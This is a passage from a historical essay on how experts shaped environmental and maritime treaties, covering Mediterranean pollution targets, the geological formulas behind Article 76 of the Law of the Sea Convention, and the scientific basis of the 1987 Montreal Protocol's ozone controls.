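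The revised text still gave no dates for particular pollutants. In 1997 MED POL helped the governments agree on a programme, separate from the protocol, that did. For mercury, cadmium and lead, the targets were to halve discharges by 2005 and to phase them out "to the fullest possible extent" by 2025. MED POL's staff therefore helped set the deadlines that Kütting had found missing. Costa, in *Environmental Cooperation in the Mediterranean*, writes that the treaty system had lost momentum since the early 1990s and struggled to get its new and amended protocols ratified. The 1996 revision took effect only in 2008.

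To measure progress towards the targets, each country had to work out how much pollution it discharged in 2003. According to Frantzi, nearly thirty years after MED POL began, most lacked enough monitoring data to do so. They calculated their discharges from standard emission factors instead.

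## Geologists and the outer limit of the continental shelf, 1969–2026

Mediterranean scientists helped widen the scope of a treaty whose lists of pollutants came from elsewhere. Geologists had a more direct influence on Article 76 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, because its text contains two of their methods for measuring the outer limit of a coastal state's rights over seabed minerals. The American geologist Hollis Hedberg proposed one method, and Piers Gardiner proposed the other, his 1 per cent sediment rule. Governments decided how far out either method could take a claim and what a claimant had to accept in return.

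### The shelf in geology and in law

Geologists divide the continental margin, the submerged edge of a continent, into a shelf, a slope and a rise. The shelf is a shallow plain next to the coast. Where it has no clear edge, geologists end it at a depth of roughly 100 to 200 metres (Persand, *A Practical Overview of Article 76 of the United Nations Convention*). The slope descends towards the deep ocean floor, commonly by about 3,000 metres at an angle of 2 to 6 degrees. The rise, found at the base of the slope on many margins, particularly in the Atlantic, is a broad wedge of sediment from the continent that thins seawards. Many Pacific margins have a narrow shelf and a steep slope that descends into a trench.

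In law, a coastal state's "continental shelf" is the area of seabed where that state alone may exploit the minerals, whatever the seabed's physical shape. The 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf set the outer limit at a water depth of 200 metres or, beyond that, wherever the depth "admits of the exploitation" of natural resources. The limit therefore moved outwards as drilling improved. In 1969 the deepest fixed production platform stood in 104 metres of water, but companies had drilled exploratory wells in 396 metres, according to the National Petroleum Council's *Petroleum Resources Under the Ocean Floor* (1969). The council, which advises the US government on behalf of the oil and gas industry, expected production at depths of 1,200 to 1,800 metres to be technically possible within ten years.

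The 1958 convention confined the test to areas "adjacent to the coast" but did not define "adjacent". Oude Elferink (2006) reports in *Article 76 of the LOSC on the Definition of the Continental Shelf* that a few legal writers thought the test could eventually let coastal states divide up the whole ocean floor.

The limit of national rights over the seabed became an urgent question in the late 1960s, when deep-sea mining began to look commercially possible. Only rich countries had the means to do it. In 1967 Malta proposed at the United Nations that an international body should own the minerals beyond national limits, and developing countries won acceptance for the idea that the area was the common heritage of mankind. The General Assembly declared in 1970 that no state could claim any part of it. But the common area was to begin where national rights ended, and nobody could say where that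 was. The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, which opened in 1973, had to set a precise limit.

### Hedberg's boundary zone

Hedberg worked for Gulf Oil for most of his career. He joined in 1928 and became vice-president for exploration in 1957, according to a memoir by his close friend Pardo (*Hollis Dow Hedberg*, 1992). He also taught geology part-time at Princeton. In 1968 the US Department of the Interior asked the National Petroleum Council for advice on the deep seabed, and a senior official described the request as a way to "take the pulse of the oil industry". Hedberg chaired the technical subcommittee that assisted with the council's report, and the chairman of Gulf's board led the main committee.

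The report based its case for a boundary on the structure of the earth's crust. Continents consist of thick, relatively light rock, whereas the crust under the oceans is thinner and denser. The continental slope is the visible sign of this change, and its base lies roughly where the continent ends. The council called this the only natural feature of the seabed that could guide a boundary. Limits by depth seemed much worse because a line at 2,500 metres, for example, would lie beyond the base of the slope in some places and halfway up it in others.

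However, the change in the crust often occurs over tens or hundreds of kilometres, and the base of the slope is not sharp either. The council therefore proposed using the base only as a guide. Governments would agree on the width of a zone on its seaward side. Each coastal state would draw its own boundary inside the zone, using straight lines between points of latitude and longitude, and an international technical agency would settle disputes. Hedberg developed this scheme over the following decade. Kerr and Keen (1985), in *Hydrographic and Geologic Concerns of Implementing Article 76*, report that he wanted the zone to be at least 100 km wide, with a commission to define it and check each state's line.

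The oil industry had an interest in a boundary this far out. The National Petroleum Council named protecting "the American mineral estate" as the main aim of US policy, and valued the oil at stake off the American coast at tens of billions of dollars. It also thought there might be more sediment, and so more places for oil to collect, beneath the slopes and rises than beneath the shelves. Hedberg's zone would have put much of that sediment under national control.

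The council proposed the same rights for every coastal state, and its boundary would have left about 80 per cent of the ocean floor outside those rights. Other scientists could check its claims about the crust without having to trust Gulf Oil. But geology cannot show that a country should own minerals as far as its continent extends. The council defended that claim by arguing that the 1958 convention already gave coastal states the whole submerged continent, and by appealing to American energy needs.

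### Gardiner's sediment formula

Gardiner had two objections to Hedberg's method. First, geologists count the rise as part of the continental margin, so a boundary close to the slope would exclude part of the land's natural extension. Second, rises vary so much in width that a zone of fixed width would suit few of them. He thought the natural outer limit was the end of the rise.

The difficulty was that a rise has no clear end, since its sediment thins out gradually towards the deep ocean floor. Some people suggested a minimum thickness, but any such figure was arbitrary. Gardiner instead made the required thickness depend on the distance from the foot of the slope. If *d* is the shortest distance from a point on the seabed to the foot, and *t* is the thickness of sedimentary rock at that point, the point qualifies when

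*t* ≥ 0.01 × *d*

A point 100 km beyond the foot therefore needs 1 km of sediment, and a point 200 km beyond it needs 2 km. Farther out to sea, the required thickness increases while the actual thickness usually decreases, and the limit is where the two are equal. A country with a thicker wedge of sediment off its coast can therefore set its limit farther out.

The formula follows the shape of a real geological feature, as Gardiner said, but the geology does not explain why the figure is 1 per cent. A ratio of 2 per cent would have used the same measurements and brought every limit set by the formula closer to land. According to Persand, the 1 per cent figure was meant to leave coastal states a significant part of the rise. That choice suited countries with wide margins, including Ireland, which sponsored the proposal.

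### The dispute over 200 miles

Many governments wanted no national rights beyond 200 nautical miles from the coast (a nautical mile is 1.852 km, and all miles in this section are nautical). Tunisia and Kenya told the conference that more than 40 African states had taken this position. Jamaica's delegate praised a single distance limit as simple and precise. The Soviet Union offered a choice between 200 miles and a depth of 500 metres.

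Tuerk (2021), who knew the debate first-hand as an Austrian delegate, gives three reasons for the resistance in *Questions Relating to the Continental Shelf Beyond 200 Nautical Miles*. First, coastal states were already about to gain a 200-mile economic zone, with rights over fish as well as minerals. Second, an international seabed area needed enough resources to be worth sharing, and some developing countries hoped that a large organisation would manage it. Third, delegates remembered the 1958 convention and doubted that a geological test could be as precise as a distance.

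Thirteen states with broad continental margins formed a group to defend their rights beyond 200 miles. Oude Elferink lists them as Canada, Venezuela, Brazil, Argentina, Norway, Iceland, the United Kingdom, Ireland, India, Sri Lanka, Madagascar, Australia and New Zealand. The group said that its members already had these rights and would not give them up. Canada argued this in 1975, citing the 1958 convention, its long practice of issuing oil and gas permits, and a 1969 judgment of the International Court of Justice that described the shelf as a "natural prolongation" of the land.

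Oude Elferink finds this argument weak. The court was dealing with boundaries between neighbours in the shallow North Sea and mentioned the outer limit only in passing. "Adjacent to the coast" probably did not include the whole margin, and a few permits could not override the rule against claims to the high seas. He accepts, though, that the old law allowed rights beyond 200 miles in some parts of the world. A universal 200-mile limit would have taken those rights from the coastal states there, so they had a strong bargaining position even if they overstated their rights.

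The conference had settled the general terms of a compromise by May 1975, before Ireland presented its formula. Wasilewski's Polish history of the negotiations, *Granice szelfu kontynentalnego na III Konferencji i w Konwencji Prawa Morza*, quotes the informal text that the committee chairmen issued that spring. The text extended the shelf to the outer edge of the continental margin, or to 200 miles where the margin was narrower, and required states to pay a share of their income from minerals beyond 200 miles. Its definition of the shelf reached the final convention almost unchanged, but opponents pointed out that neither scientists nor the definition's supporters could say exactly where a margin ended.

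### The Irish text of 1976

Ireland filled the gap with an informal paper at the conference's fourth session in 1976. Under the paper's proposal, a state could locate the outer edge of the margin by Gardiner's ratio or by a distance of up to 60 miles from the foot of the slope, a version of Hedberg's proposal. With either method, the state would join its chosen points with straight lines no more than 60 miles long. Persand writes that the Irish amendments also called for an international commission to act as a "watchdog" against excessive claims.

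Paragraphs 4 and 7 of Article 76 repeat the Irish text almost word for word, down to the phrase "the shortest distance from such point to the foot of the continental slope". This is clear evidence that experts influenced the drafting by supplying words and numbers. The broad-margin states already wanted the whole margin before Gardiner offered a formula, so his work does not explain why they sought more than 200 miles, but it did give their claim a definite outer limit. Without it, they might have obtained a depth limit or Hedberg's zone, and the shelf of many countries would now have a different shape.

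The Irish text also departed from Hedberg's idea by measuring from an exact foot of the slope, whereas he had treated the base as a broad and uncertain feature. Unless there was evidence to the contrary, the foot was "the point of maximum change in the gradient at its base". The limit of 60 miles, about 111 km, was close to the minimum width Hedberg wanted for his zone, and states could still choose points anywhere within that distance. But a government that wants as much seabed as possible will measure the full 60 miles, so an error in locating the foot moves its boundary by the same amount.

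Gardiner, speaking as an Irish delegate, defended the text on 23 June 1977. He presented it as a concession, since it stopped broad-margin states from claiming their entire margins, and said existing techniques could measure the sediment. He also offered to demonstrate the method on Ireland's margin. Australia's delegate reported that his country had tried the techniques and found them satisfactory. Japan's delegate replied that his country had done all it could and failed, because sediment was hard to measure at the outer edge of the margin. Japan preferred the 60-mile option.

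Colombia asked for a study of what the rival formulas would mean in practice. The conference's secretariat issued a preliminary study for the 1978 session, and the Lamont geological observatory at Columbia University worked on the subject with two international bodies. According to Kerr and Keen, the UN study warned that some areas might have too few seismic surveys to provide the measurements the sediment formula required every 60 miles. A group of mapping experts also told the conference that the foot of the slope would be difficult to draw on a world map.

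Delegates may still have formed too simple a picture of the continental slope. Persand reports that, in the opinion of Carleton and colleagues, cross-sections shown at the conference misled the drafters because they stretched the vertical scale so much that slopes appeared to descend at 30 to 45 degrees. Such drawings show the foot of the slope as a sharp corner, whereas on a real slope of a few degrees it may be a gentle curve many kilometres long.

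### What governments added

Under the final article, a point that qualifies under either formula must also lie within 350 miles of the baselines (usually the low-water line along the coast) or within 100 miles of the 2,500-metre isobath, the line that joins points at that depth. A state may use whichever limit is more generous, except on submarine ridges, where the 350-mile limit always applies. This exception does not cover features such as plateaux and banks that are natural parts of the margin. The final article also excludes "oceanic ridges" from the margin. The Irish version did not contain those words.

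These constraints served a political purpose. Governments that feared very large claims needed a maximum they could understand without a seismic survey. Geologically, where a continent ends does not depend on its distance from shore, and Hedberg had rejected limits set at a fixed depth.

The second condition, set out in Article 82, requires a state to pay the International Seabed Authority part of the value of what it extracts beyond 200 miles, in cash or in kind. The Authority distributes these payments among the parties. They start in the sixth year of production at a site, at 1 per cent, and rise by one percentage point a year to 7 per cent. A developing country that is a net importer of the mineral does not have to pay. Tuerk and Oude Elferink both treat this article as a concession that the broad-margin states made in exchange for Article 76.

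Both also treat the review commission as a concession. A state normally draws the limits of its own maritime zones, and others can object only afterwards. Here it must first submit its data to the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf. But the National Petroleum Council had already proposed an international technical agency in 1969, and Hedberg continued to support one, so the idea did not begin as a political concession. States bargained mainly over the commission's authority. An earlier draft would have let a state set final limits after "taking into account" the commission's recommendations. In 1980 the chairman of the negotiating committee changed this to "on the basis of" them. States with little or no coast supported the change, while several broad-margin states opposed it or had reservations.

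Governments made an exception for the southern Bay of Bengal. Rivers from the Himalayas have carried so much sediment into the bay that most of the margin there lies under the rise, and the ordinary formulas would have excluded over half of it. A statement annexed to the conference's Final Act therefore lets a state in the southern part of the bay, if it meets certain geological conditions, extend its shelf to points where the sediment is at least 1 km thick. Sri Lanka was the main beneficiary. The exception uses a fixed thickness, the approach that Gardiner's ratio had replaced.

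The broad-margin states did well overall. Tuerk cites an estimate that their success reduced the international seabed by about 30 million square kilometres. He also writes that about 97 per cent of offshore oil and gas is now under national jurisdiction. Although the article contained a version of Hedberg's formula, Pardo records that Hedberg called the compromise a "hodgepodge and travesty" and wrote repeatedly between 1973 and 1983 to urge the United States not to sign.

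### A worked example

Suppose the foot of the slope lies 230 miles from a country's baselines and the 2,500-metre isobath lies at 215 miles. Surveyors find sediment 3 km thick at a point 160 miles beyond the foot. That distance is 296 km, and 1 per cent of it is 2.96 km, so the point just passes Gardiner's test.

| Measurement | Calculation | Miles from the baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Hedberg point | 230 + 60 | 290 |
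| Gardiner point | 230 + 160 | 390 |
| Distance constraint | fixed | 350 |
| Depth constraint | 215 + 100 | 315 |
| Outer limit of the shelf | Gardiner point, cut back to the more generous constraint | 350 |

The country would use Gardiner's formula here, because it reaches 100 miles further than Hedberg's. The point at 390 miles lies beyond both constraints, so the country's shelf ends at 350. The last 40 miles of qualifying sediment belong to the international area. Along another part of the coast, where the sediment is thin, the same country could use Hedberg's formula instead.

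The depth constraint is easy to misread. Kerr and Keen state it correctly in their text, but the final step of their summary table measures the 100 miles from the foot of the slope instead of the isobath. This makes no difference in their example, because 230 + 100 is 330, still less than 350. On a wider margin, with the isobath at 265 miles and the foot at 280, the correct constraint would be 365 miles, but the table would give 380.

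### Finding the foot and measuring the sediment

Both formulas start from the foot of the slope, so applying them depends on whether surveyors can find it. Kerr and Keen, who directed hydrographic and geological institutes in Nova Scotia, applied the gradient test to eleven detailed profiles of the seabed off eastern Canada and found that it did not identify the foot unambiguously. On most of the profiles the slope flattened gradually, and on four the seabed rose again before it continued down. The test also tended to place the foot considerably closer to land than it was on Hedberg's published profiles, which would move the limits under both formulas closer to land.

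Gardiner had written in 1978 that surveyors could accurately locate the base of the slope on margins wider than 200 miles. Kerr and Keen concluded that this claim "must surely be questioned". They acknowledged that eleven profiles from one coast could not show how often the problem occurs worldwide. But Canada was a leading member of the broad-margin group and had unusually good data. If the test was ambiguous there, countries with fewer surveys could expect trouble too.

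Sediment thickness is harder to measure than water depth. A survey ship sends sound into the seabed and times the echo from the solid rock underneath. To turn that time into a thickness, geologists need to know how fast sound travels through each layer, and they have to decide which echo marks the bottom of the sediment. Under a 1 per cent rule, an error of 100 metres moves the limit by 10 km if the layer has an even thickness. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *Technical Aspects Relating to the Implementation of the Draft Convention* (1981) noted that only drilling could establish the thickness with certainty, and that scientists had drilled only about 700 such holes in the deep ocean. It also recommended averaging several profiles to find the foot of the continental slope, because canyons and landslides distort any single profile.

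Even the words "sedimentary rocks" were open to dispute. Surveys on both sides of the Atlantic had shown thick layers that tilted down towards the ocean, close to where the continental crust ended. Some geologists thought they were sediment and others lava. Parson and Roberts worked out what this meant for the Irish formula in *Dipping Reflector Sequences in the Vicinity of the Continent-Ocean Transition* (1981), an internal study for the British Department of Energy. They thought the layers closest to the continents were mainly sediment with some volcanic material. But if the layers were lava, the margin, measured from a buried ridge on its landward side, would be about 65 per cent narrower west of Rockall, in the north-east Atlantic, and could be more than 85 per cent narrower off East Greenland.

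Choosing between 1 and 2 per cent could not have protected the formula from that problem. Governments adopted the phrase the next year without defining it, so someone would have to interpret it once the first claims arrived. The oceanographic commission's experts had stayed out of the matter because they thought a scientific mapping body should not interpret a legal text.

### How the Commission reads the article

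That task fell to the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf. The parties elect its 21 members, who are specialists in geology, geophysics or hydrography and serve in a personal capacity. None is elected as a lawyer, although much of their work is deciding what Article 76 means.

In 1999 the Commission published guidelines that divide the search for the foot of the slope into two steps. First, the state identifies a region called the base of the slope, where the lower slope merges into the rise or, if there is no rise, into the deep ocean floor. It may use both depth measurements and geological evidence. Then it finds the point in that region where the gradient changes most, using depth measurements alone. The first step partly restores Hedberg's broad base, and it prevents a steep ledge halfway down the slope from counting as the foot.

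The guidelines also interpret "evidence to the contrary", which the article leaves unexplained. Persand reports that the Commission treats the phrase as permission to rely on the best geological and geophysical evidence where the change in gradient does not reliably locate the foot. This sensibly addresses the difficulty Kerr and Keen found, but it leaves more to judgement than the drafters seem to have intended. Tuerk quotes a Commission member who said in 2018 that gaps in the article had introduced "a measure of subjectivity". Tuerk also recalls that Gardiner repeatedly assured him and other delegates that the formula would be easy to apply.

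The Commission can only make recommendations, but limits that a state sets on the basis of them are "final and binding". A state that disagrees with the recommendations must make a new or revised submission. Oude Elferink argues that a state need not copy the Commission's line exactly, as long as it follows the reasoning behind that line. If the Commission has moved the foot of the slope, for instance, the state may draw any lawful limit from the new foot. The Commission has no power to rule on whether the state has complied, so another government would have to object.

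The Commission also has no power over boundaries between neighbours, and it generally does not recommend limits in an area that two states claim. Bangladesh and Myanmar had overlapping claims in the Bay of Bengal, so the Commission put off both submissions. Courts, meanwhile, had mostly avoided drawing boundaries beyond 200 miles until the Commission had reported. In 2012 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ended the deadlock by dividing the shelf between the two countries without waiting for recommendations.

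Most of the delay has a simpler cause, the number of states involved. The group that defended broad margins had 13 members, but Oude Elferink cites an estimate that about 40 or more states have a shelf beyond 200 miles under the article. Each has ten years from joining the convention to submit its data, and the surveys are expensive. In 1975 the mapping experts asked the UN Development Programme for $130,000 a year to train people from coastal states, but it refused. By 2001 developing countries were struggling to meet the deadline, so the parties agreed that the ten years would start in May 1999 for the earliest members.

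Only Russia, Brazil, Australia and Ireland had made submissions by August 2005. Many more arrived as the new deadline approached in 2009, far faster than the Commission could handle them, since seven of its members normally examine each one in detail. Some governments that filed then were still waiting for recommendations well into the 2020s. A state keeps its rights while it waits, because they exist whether or not it has set an outer limit. But it cannot be sure which blocks of seabed it may license to an oil company and which belong to the international area.

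## Atmospheric scientists and the Montreal Protocol, 1974–1987

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy ozone in the stratosphere, the part of the atmosphere roughly 10 to 50 km up, where ozone absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. It contains numbers that scientists worked out while governments were still arguing about which chemicals to control. Annex A gives all but one of the listed chemicals an ozone depletion potential, which is the ozone loss caused by a given mass of a substance relative to the same mass of CFC-11. A scientific group recommended these values in April 1987 and governments adopted them unchanged in September, but governments settled the size and dates of the cuts by bargaining.

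### The chlorine hypothesis

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Manufacturers used them in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and solvents because they do not burn, are not very poisonous and hardly react with anything. The British scientist James Lovelock detected them in the atmosphere with an instrument he had designed. Lovelock assumed they were harmless, according to Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992).

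Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the CFCs eventually went. They published their answer in *Nature* in June 1974:

1. Nothing in the lower atmosphere removes CFCs. They do not dissolve in rain, and the sunlight that reaches the ground is too weak to break them up, so they accumulate.
2. Air currents slowly carry them into the stratosphere, where stronger ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom.
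3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The last two steps turn an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom into two ordinary oxygen molecules and leave the chlorine free to repeat the cycle. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it forms a more stable compound and returns to the lower atmosphere, where rain washes it out. Because CFCs last for decades, a government that waited for a measurable loss of ozone would also face the effects of all the CFCs its factories had released in the meantime.

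The hypothesis left the size of the ozone loss uncertain, because chlorine also reacts with many other gases. Haas notes that at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 light-driven processes take place in the stratosphere, and that most models used about 150 of them or fewer. A new laboratory measurement of one reaction could greatly change the predicted loss. Successive reports by the US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 7 per cent in 1976, 16.5 per cent in 1979, 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984.

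Forecasts of CFC use also mattered. In one comparison Haas cites, the predicted harm to health was 90 per cent greater if emissions grew by 2.5 per cent a year than if they grew by 1.2 per cent.

### A convention without controls

International scientific work began soon after the hypothesis appeared. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) issued its first statement on the ozone layer in 1975, and in 1977 it helped UNEP prepare a meeting of government experts that drew up a research plan. UNEP's governing council set up a negotiating group in 1981, but the history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* dates the first specific proposal to control CFCs to 1983.

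By then the two main groups of producers had different rules at home. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. The European Community had capped its capacity to produce CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1980 and reduced their use in spray cans by about a third. The Toronto Group, which included the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries, proposed international cuts that began with spray cans, while the Community proposed a cap on production capacity. Each side was asking the other to adopt a rule it had already met. European factories also had spare capacity, so a cap would have let them keep increasing output for years.

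Scientists could not break this deadlock, because their predictions of ozone loss were at their lowest just as the talks reached their final stage. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which governments adopted on 22 March 1985, therefore requires "appropriate measures" without saying what they are. Its detailed provisions cover research, monitoring and the exchange of information, which even governments that doubted the danger could accept. An annex lists the questions to study and the chemicals thought to affect ozone.

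The conference also passed a resolution urging states to control their CFC emissions "to the maximum extent practicable" until a protocol took effect. UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987) quotes this passage and repeats the appeal.

### A joint assessment and a disputed model

Governments had relied on separate national reviews, so each side had a report to quote against the other. In 1985 NASA, WMO, UNEP and several other bodies organised a single scientific assessment. About 150 scientists from 11 countries contributed to its three volumes, which appeared early in 1986.

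Two workshops that year dealt with policy. The first, in Rome, covered the production and uses of CFCs. The second met at Leesburg, Virginia, from 8 to 12 September, according to UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986). UNEP's agenda covered possible control strategies and their effects on production, the atmosphere, costs, trade and fairness between countries. The participants elected as chairman Richard Benedick, the State Department official who later led the American delegation. A UNEP steering committee had hoped that a conference in April 1987 would adopt the protocol, but the negotiators were far from ready by then.

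The delegates negotiating the Montreal Protocol disagreed over models of ozone depletion. At their second session, in Vienna in February 1987, the United States circulated an analysis by its Environmental Protection Agency of how various controls would affect ozone. It came from a single simplified model, and other delegations could not judge how reliable it was. Mostafa Tolba, executive director of the United Nations Environment Programme, later told the negotiators that European and American delegates had left Vienna with quite different predictions. He had worried that governments would use the scientific debate as an excuse to do nothing.

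### What the modellers ran at Würzburg

UNEP brought seven experts together in Würzburg, West Germany, on 9 and 10 April. Four worked in the United States, and the others came from Belgium, Norway and Britain. UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments of Ozone Layer* (1987) describes the five models they compared. Three treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, and a fourth, from Norway, also allowed for differences in latitude. The fifth was a simplified version of one of the column models, fast enough to run every option.

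The options came from a draft article on controls by Winfried Lang, the Austrian diplomat who chaired the negotiations. The EPA used possible versions of the article to make nine forecasts of emissions to 2050. In eight of them, developing countries could increase their use of CFCs, and in most of those eight, some developed countries stayed outside the rules. The forecasts put CFC-11 emissions in 1990 at about 343 million kg.

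| Controls in developed countries | Compliance by developed countries | CFC-11 emissions in 2050 (million kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on CFC-11 and CFC-12 | 80% | 990 |
| 25% cut in CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-113 | 80% | 901 |
| 50% cut in the main CFCs and halons | 80% | 844 |
| 50% cut in the main CFCs and halons | 100% | 657 |

In these forecasts, halving the permitted level instead of freezing it lowered emissions in 2050 by 146 million kg, and bringing in the remaining developed countries lowered them by a further 187 million kg. Participation therefore mattered at least as much in the forecasts as the size of the cut. This finding was useful to diplomats who had argued mostly about percentages.

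For the first option, the models predicted a global ozone loss of 6.1 to 10.2 per cent by 2050. Their results agreed within a factor of two across the four options that the experts used for comparison. The experts also calculated that a true worldwide freeze on the main CFCs and halons, at or below 1990 levels, would keep the loss under 2 per cent.

Tolba told the next negotiating session, in Geneva at the end of April, that nobody could any longer oppose controls "on the ground of scientific dissent". The modellers had been more careful, warning that the models handled chemistry in much the same way, so a single mistake could affect all of them, and that nobody had yet properly tested any of them against the real atmosphere. Two of the five models also came from the same American laboratory. The modellers' meeting therefore showed that the predictions depended less on the choice of model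 than on the choice of controls, but it did not show that the predictions were right. This finding was still enough to stop delegations from rejecting the American analysis merely because it was American.

The weakest input was the EPA's estimate that developing countries accounted for 24 per cent of CFC-11 use in 1985. Because that use was projected to grow for decades, the starting figure had a "dominating influence" on the results. The experts asked for simpler model runs. UNEP's addendum to the Würzburg report (1987) compared starting shares of 25 and 10 per cent and found that the predicted ozone loss depended strongly on which share was used. In Geneva, representatives of European CFC producers questioned both the share and the growth rates. Japan's delegate complained that his country had not been invited to Würzburg.

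### The list and the weights

The European Community's proposals covered only CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most widely used CFCs. The Würzburg experts concluded that controlling these two would not be enough, because use of CFC-113, a solvent, was growing fast. They were also concerned about halons, the bromine compounds in some fire extinguishers. Bromine destroys ozone more efficiently than chlorine, and it becomes more destructive as chlorine increases.

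A scientific group at the Geneva session turned these concerns into a list. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) contains its recommended potentials and rough production figures. Multiplying the two gives each chemical's approximate weight in the problem as it then stood:

| Chemical | Production in 1985 (million kg) | Potential | Weighted amount | Share | In Annex A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
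| CFC-12 | 440 | 1.0 | 440 | 40% | yes |
| CFC-11 | 340 | 1.0 | 340 | 31% | yes |
| CFC-113 | 160 | 0.8 | 128 | 12% | yes |
| Halon-1301 | about 10 | 10 | 100 | 9% | yes |
| Methyl chloroform | 550 | 0.1 | 55 | 5% | no |
| Halon-1211 | about 10 | 3 | 30 | 3% | yes |
| CFC-22 | 210 | 0.05 | 11 | 1% | no |

The group also listed CFC-114 and CFC-115, although industry made very little of either, because manufacturers could switch to them if a protocol controlled only the common CFCs. Both have high ozone-depletion potentials, and they remain in the atmosphere for about 180 and 380 years, respectively. The scientists therefore advised negotiators to treat all the long-lived, fully halogenated chemicals, which contain no hydrogen, as one group. CFC-22 does contain hydrogen, which lets it break down lower in the atmosphere. It therefore has a low ozone-depletion potential and looked like a useful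 replacement.

The ozone-depleting potentials in the treaty can be traced to the scientists' models. For CFC-113, two American models at Würzburg gave 0.84 and 0.78, and the Geneva group recommended 0.8, the value in Annex A. For halon-1301, the models gave 8 and 11.4, and the group recommended 10, which is also the value in the annex. All seven of the group's values for CFCs and halons match those in the annex. The scientists had called four of them provisional, and a footnote to the annex describes them all as estimates that the parties will revise.

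Governments took longer to accept the list of chemicals than the weights. In April they agreed on CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-113 but left CFC-114 and CFC-115 in square brackets. One delegate objected that the group had no mandate to discuss halons, so Tolba promised to ask UNEP's governing council for one. UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987), which came out in July, still had brackets in its title around both "Chlorofluorocarbons" and "and Other Ozone-Depleting Substances".

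The final annex lists all five CFCs and three halons, but the ozone-depleting potential of halon-2402 is given as "to be determined". The annex omits carbon tetrachloride, although the Würzburg models had put its potential at about 1 and the forecasts put its 1985 emissions at about 71 million kg. The Geneva table had also omitted it, and governments added it to the protocol only in a later amendment.

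### How the 1987 text works

Article 3 requires each country to multiply its production of every listed chemical by that chemical's ozone-depleting potential in Annex A and add up the results. Countries do the same for imports and exports. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports. Article 2 limits these weighted totals rather than the amount of any single chemical.

Suppose a country consumed 10,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 5,000 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986. Its weighted total is

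(10,000 × 1.0) + (5,000 × 0.8) = 14,000 tonnes

A 20 per cent cut lowers the limit to 11,200. The country can meet it by giving up 2,800 tonnes of CFC-11, or 3,500 tonnes of CFC-113, or some of each. A 50 per cent cut lowers the limit to 7,000. If the country's electronics firms depend on CFC-113, it can keep all 5,000 tonnes of it and reduce CFC-11 from 10,000 tonnes to 3,000.

This choice made a longer list easier to accept, because a government could agree to control a chemical without promising to use less of it. However, countries calculate a separate total for each group, so they cannot offset extra halons by cutting CFCs. The United States had asked for a single weighted total that included halons.

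The five CFCs face three limits, each a percentage of the country's weighted total in 1986:

- 100 per cent from the seventh month after the protocol enters into force;
- 80 per cent from July 1993;
- 50 per cent from July 1998.

For halons, the protocol requires only a freeze, starting three years after it enters into force. Production may exceed these limits somewhat to supply developing countries or to let producers move output between countries. After 1998, for example, a country's factories may make up to 65 per cent of the 1986 amount.

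### Where the 50 per cent came from

The Würzburg experts had modelled a 50 per cent cut but did not identify it as safe. They found that ozone would decline under every option they examined. The 50 per cent figure is better explained by several months of negotiating offers.

Lang's draft had given a range of 10 to 50 per cent, with a note that the numbers were illustrative. In Geneva, Tolba proposed a freeze in 1990 and then a cut of 20 percentage points every two years, which would have ended production by 2000. The United States wanted to phase out nearly all uses in steps. Switzerland proposed 50 per cent within five years. The European Community offered 20 per cent and said a stricter protocol would lose important producers.

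By the end of the session governments had agreed on a 20 per cent cut and were still disputing a further 30 per cent. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported on 1 May that American experts thought the agreement too weak. The final text contains both cuts, a total of 50 per cent.

The rule for the second cut mattered as much as its size. One version of the April draft required a majority of the parties to vote for the cut, while the other let it happen unless two thirds voted against it. The final text follows the second version and also requires those voting against the cut to represent two thirds of the parties' consumption. A country that wanted to stop the cut therefore had to win a vote, whereas under the first version, if no vote was held, the cut would not have happened.

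Bargaining also produced the allowance for developing countries. The April draft would have exempted countries that used less than 0.1 or 0.2 kg per person, for five or ten years. Article 5 raised the threshold to 0.3 kg and allowed ten years. Argentina's delegate had argued that industrial countries caused more than 80 per cent of the pollution and could not expect the same restraint from everyone. Atmospheric models could estimate how much ozone such an allowance would destroy, but could not determine a fair way to share the remaining emissions. Ghana's representative pointed out that very few experts from developing countries were helping to write the text.

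Other clauses accommodated particular parties. Member states of the European Community may meet the consumption limits jointly, as the Community had asked. A country may also count the output of factories already under construction if its legislation included them before 1987, which suited the Soviet Union and its five-year plan.

### Did experts cause the protocol?

Haas's 1992 study credits an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials with influencing both when governments acted and how strict the controls were. It draws on more than 35 interviews and on files from UNEP and the State Department. In his account, the community's most important success was winning over the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, because their decisions changed the situation for every other government and firm. Benedick's own history, *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), also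 gives much of the credit to cooperation between scientists and diplomats.

The course of the negotiations supports part of this. Uncertain officials asked for a comparison of models and received one within weeks, and scientific advice then extended the list beyond what the European Community had offered. But the membership of the epistemic community weakens the argument. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* names the people Haas counted as members, including Rowland, Molina and Robert Watson of NASA, but also Benedick and his superior at the State Department, John Negroponte. If the officials who made American policy belonged to the community, the match between that policy and the community's views is hardly surprising. The claim needs evidence that scientists changed these officials' minds first.

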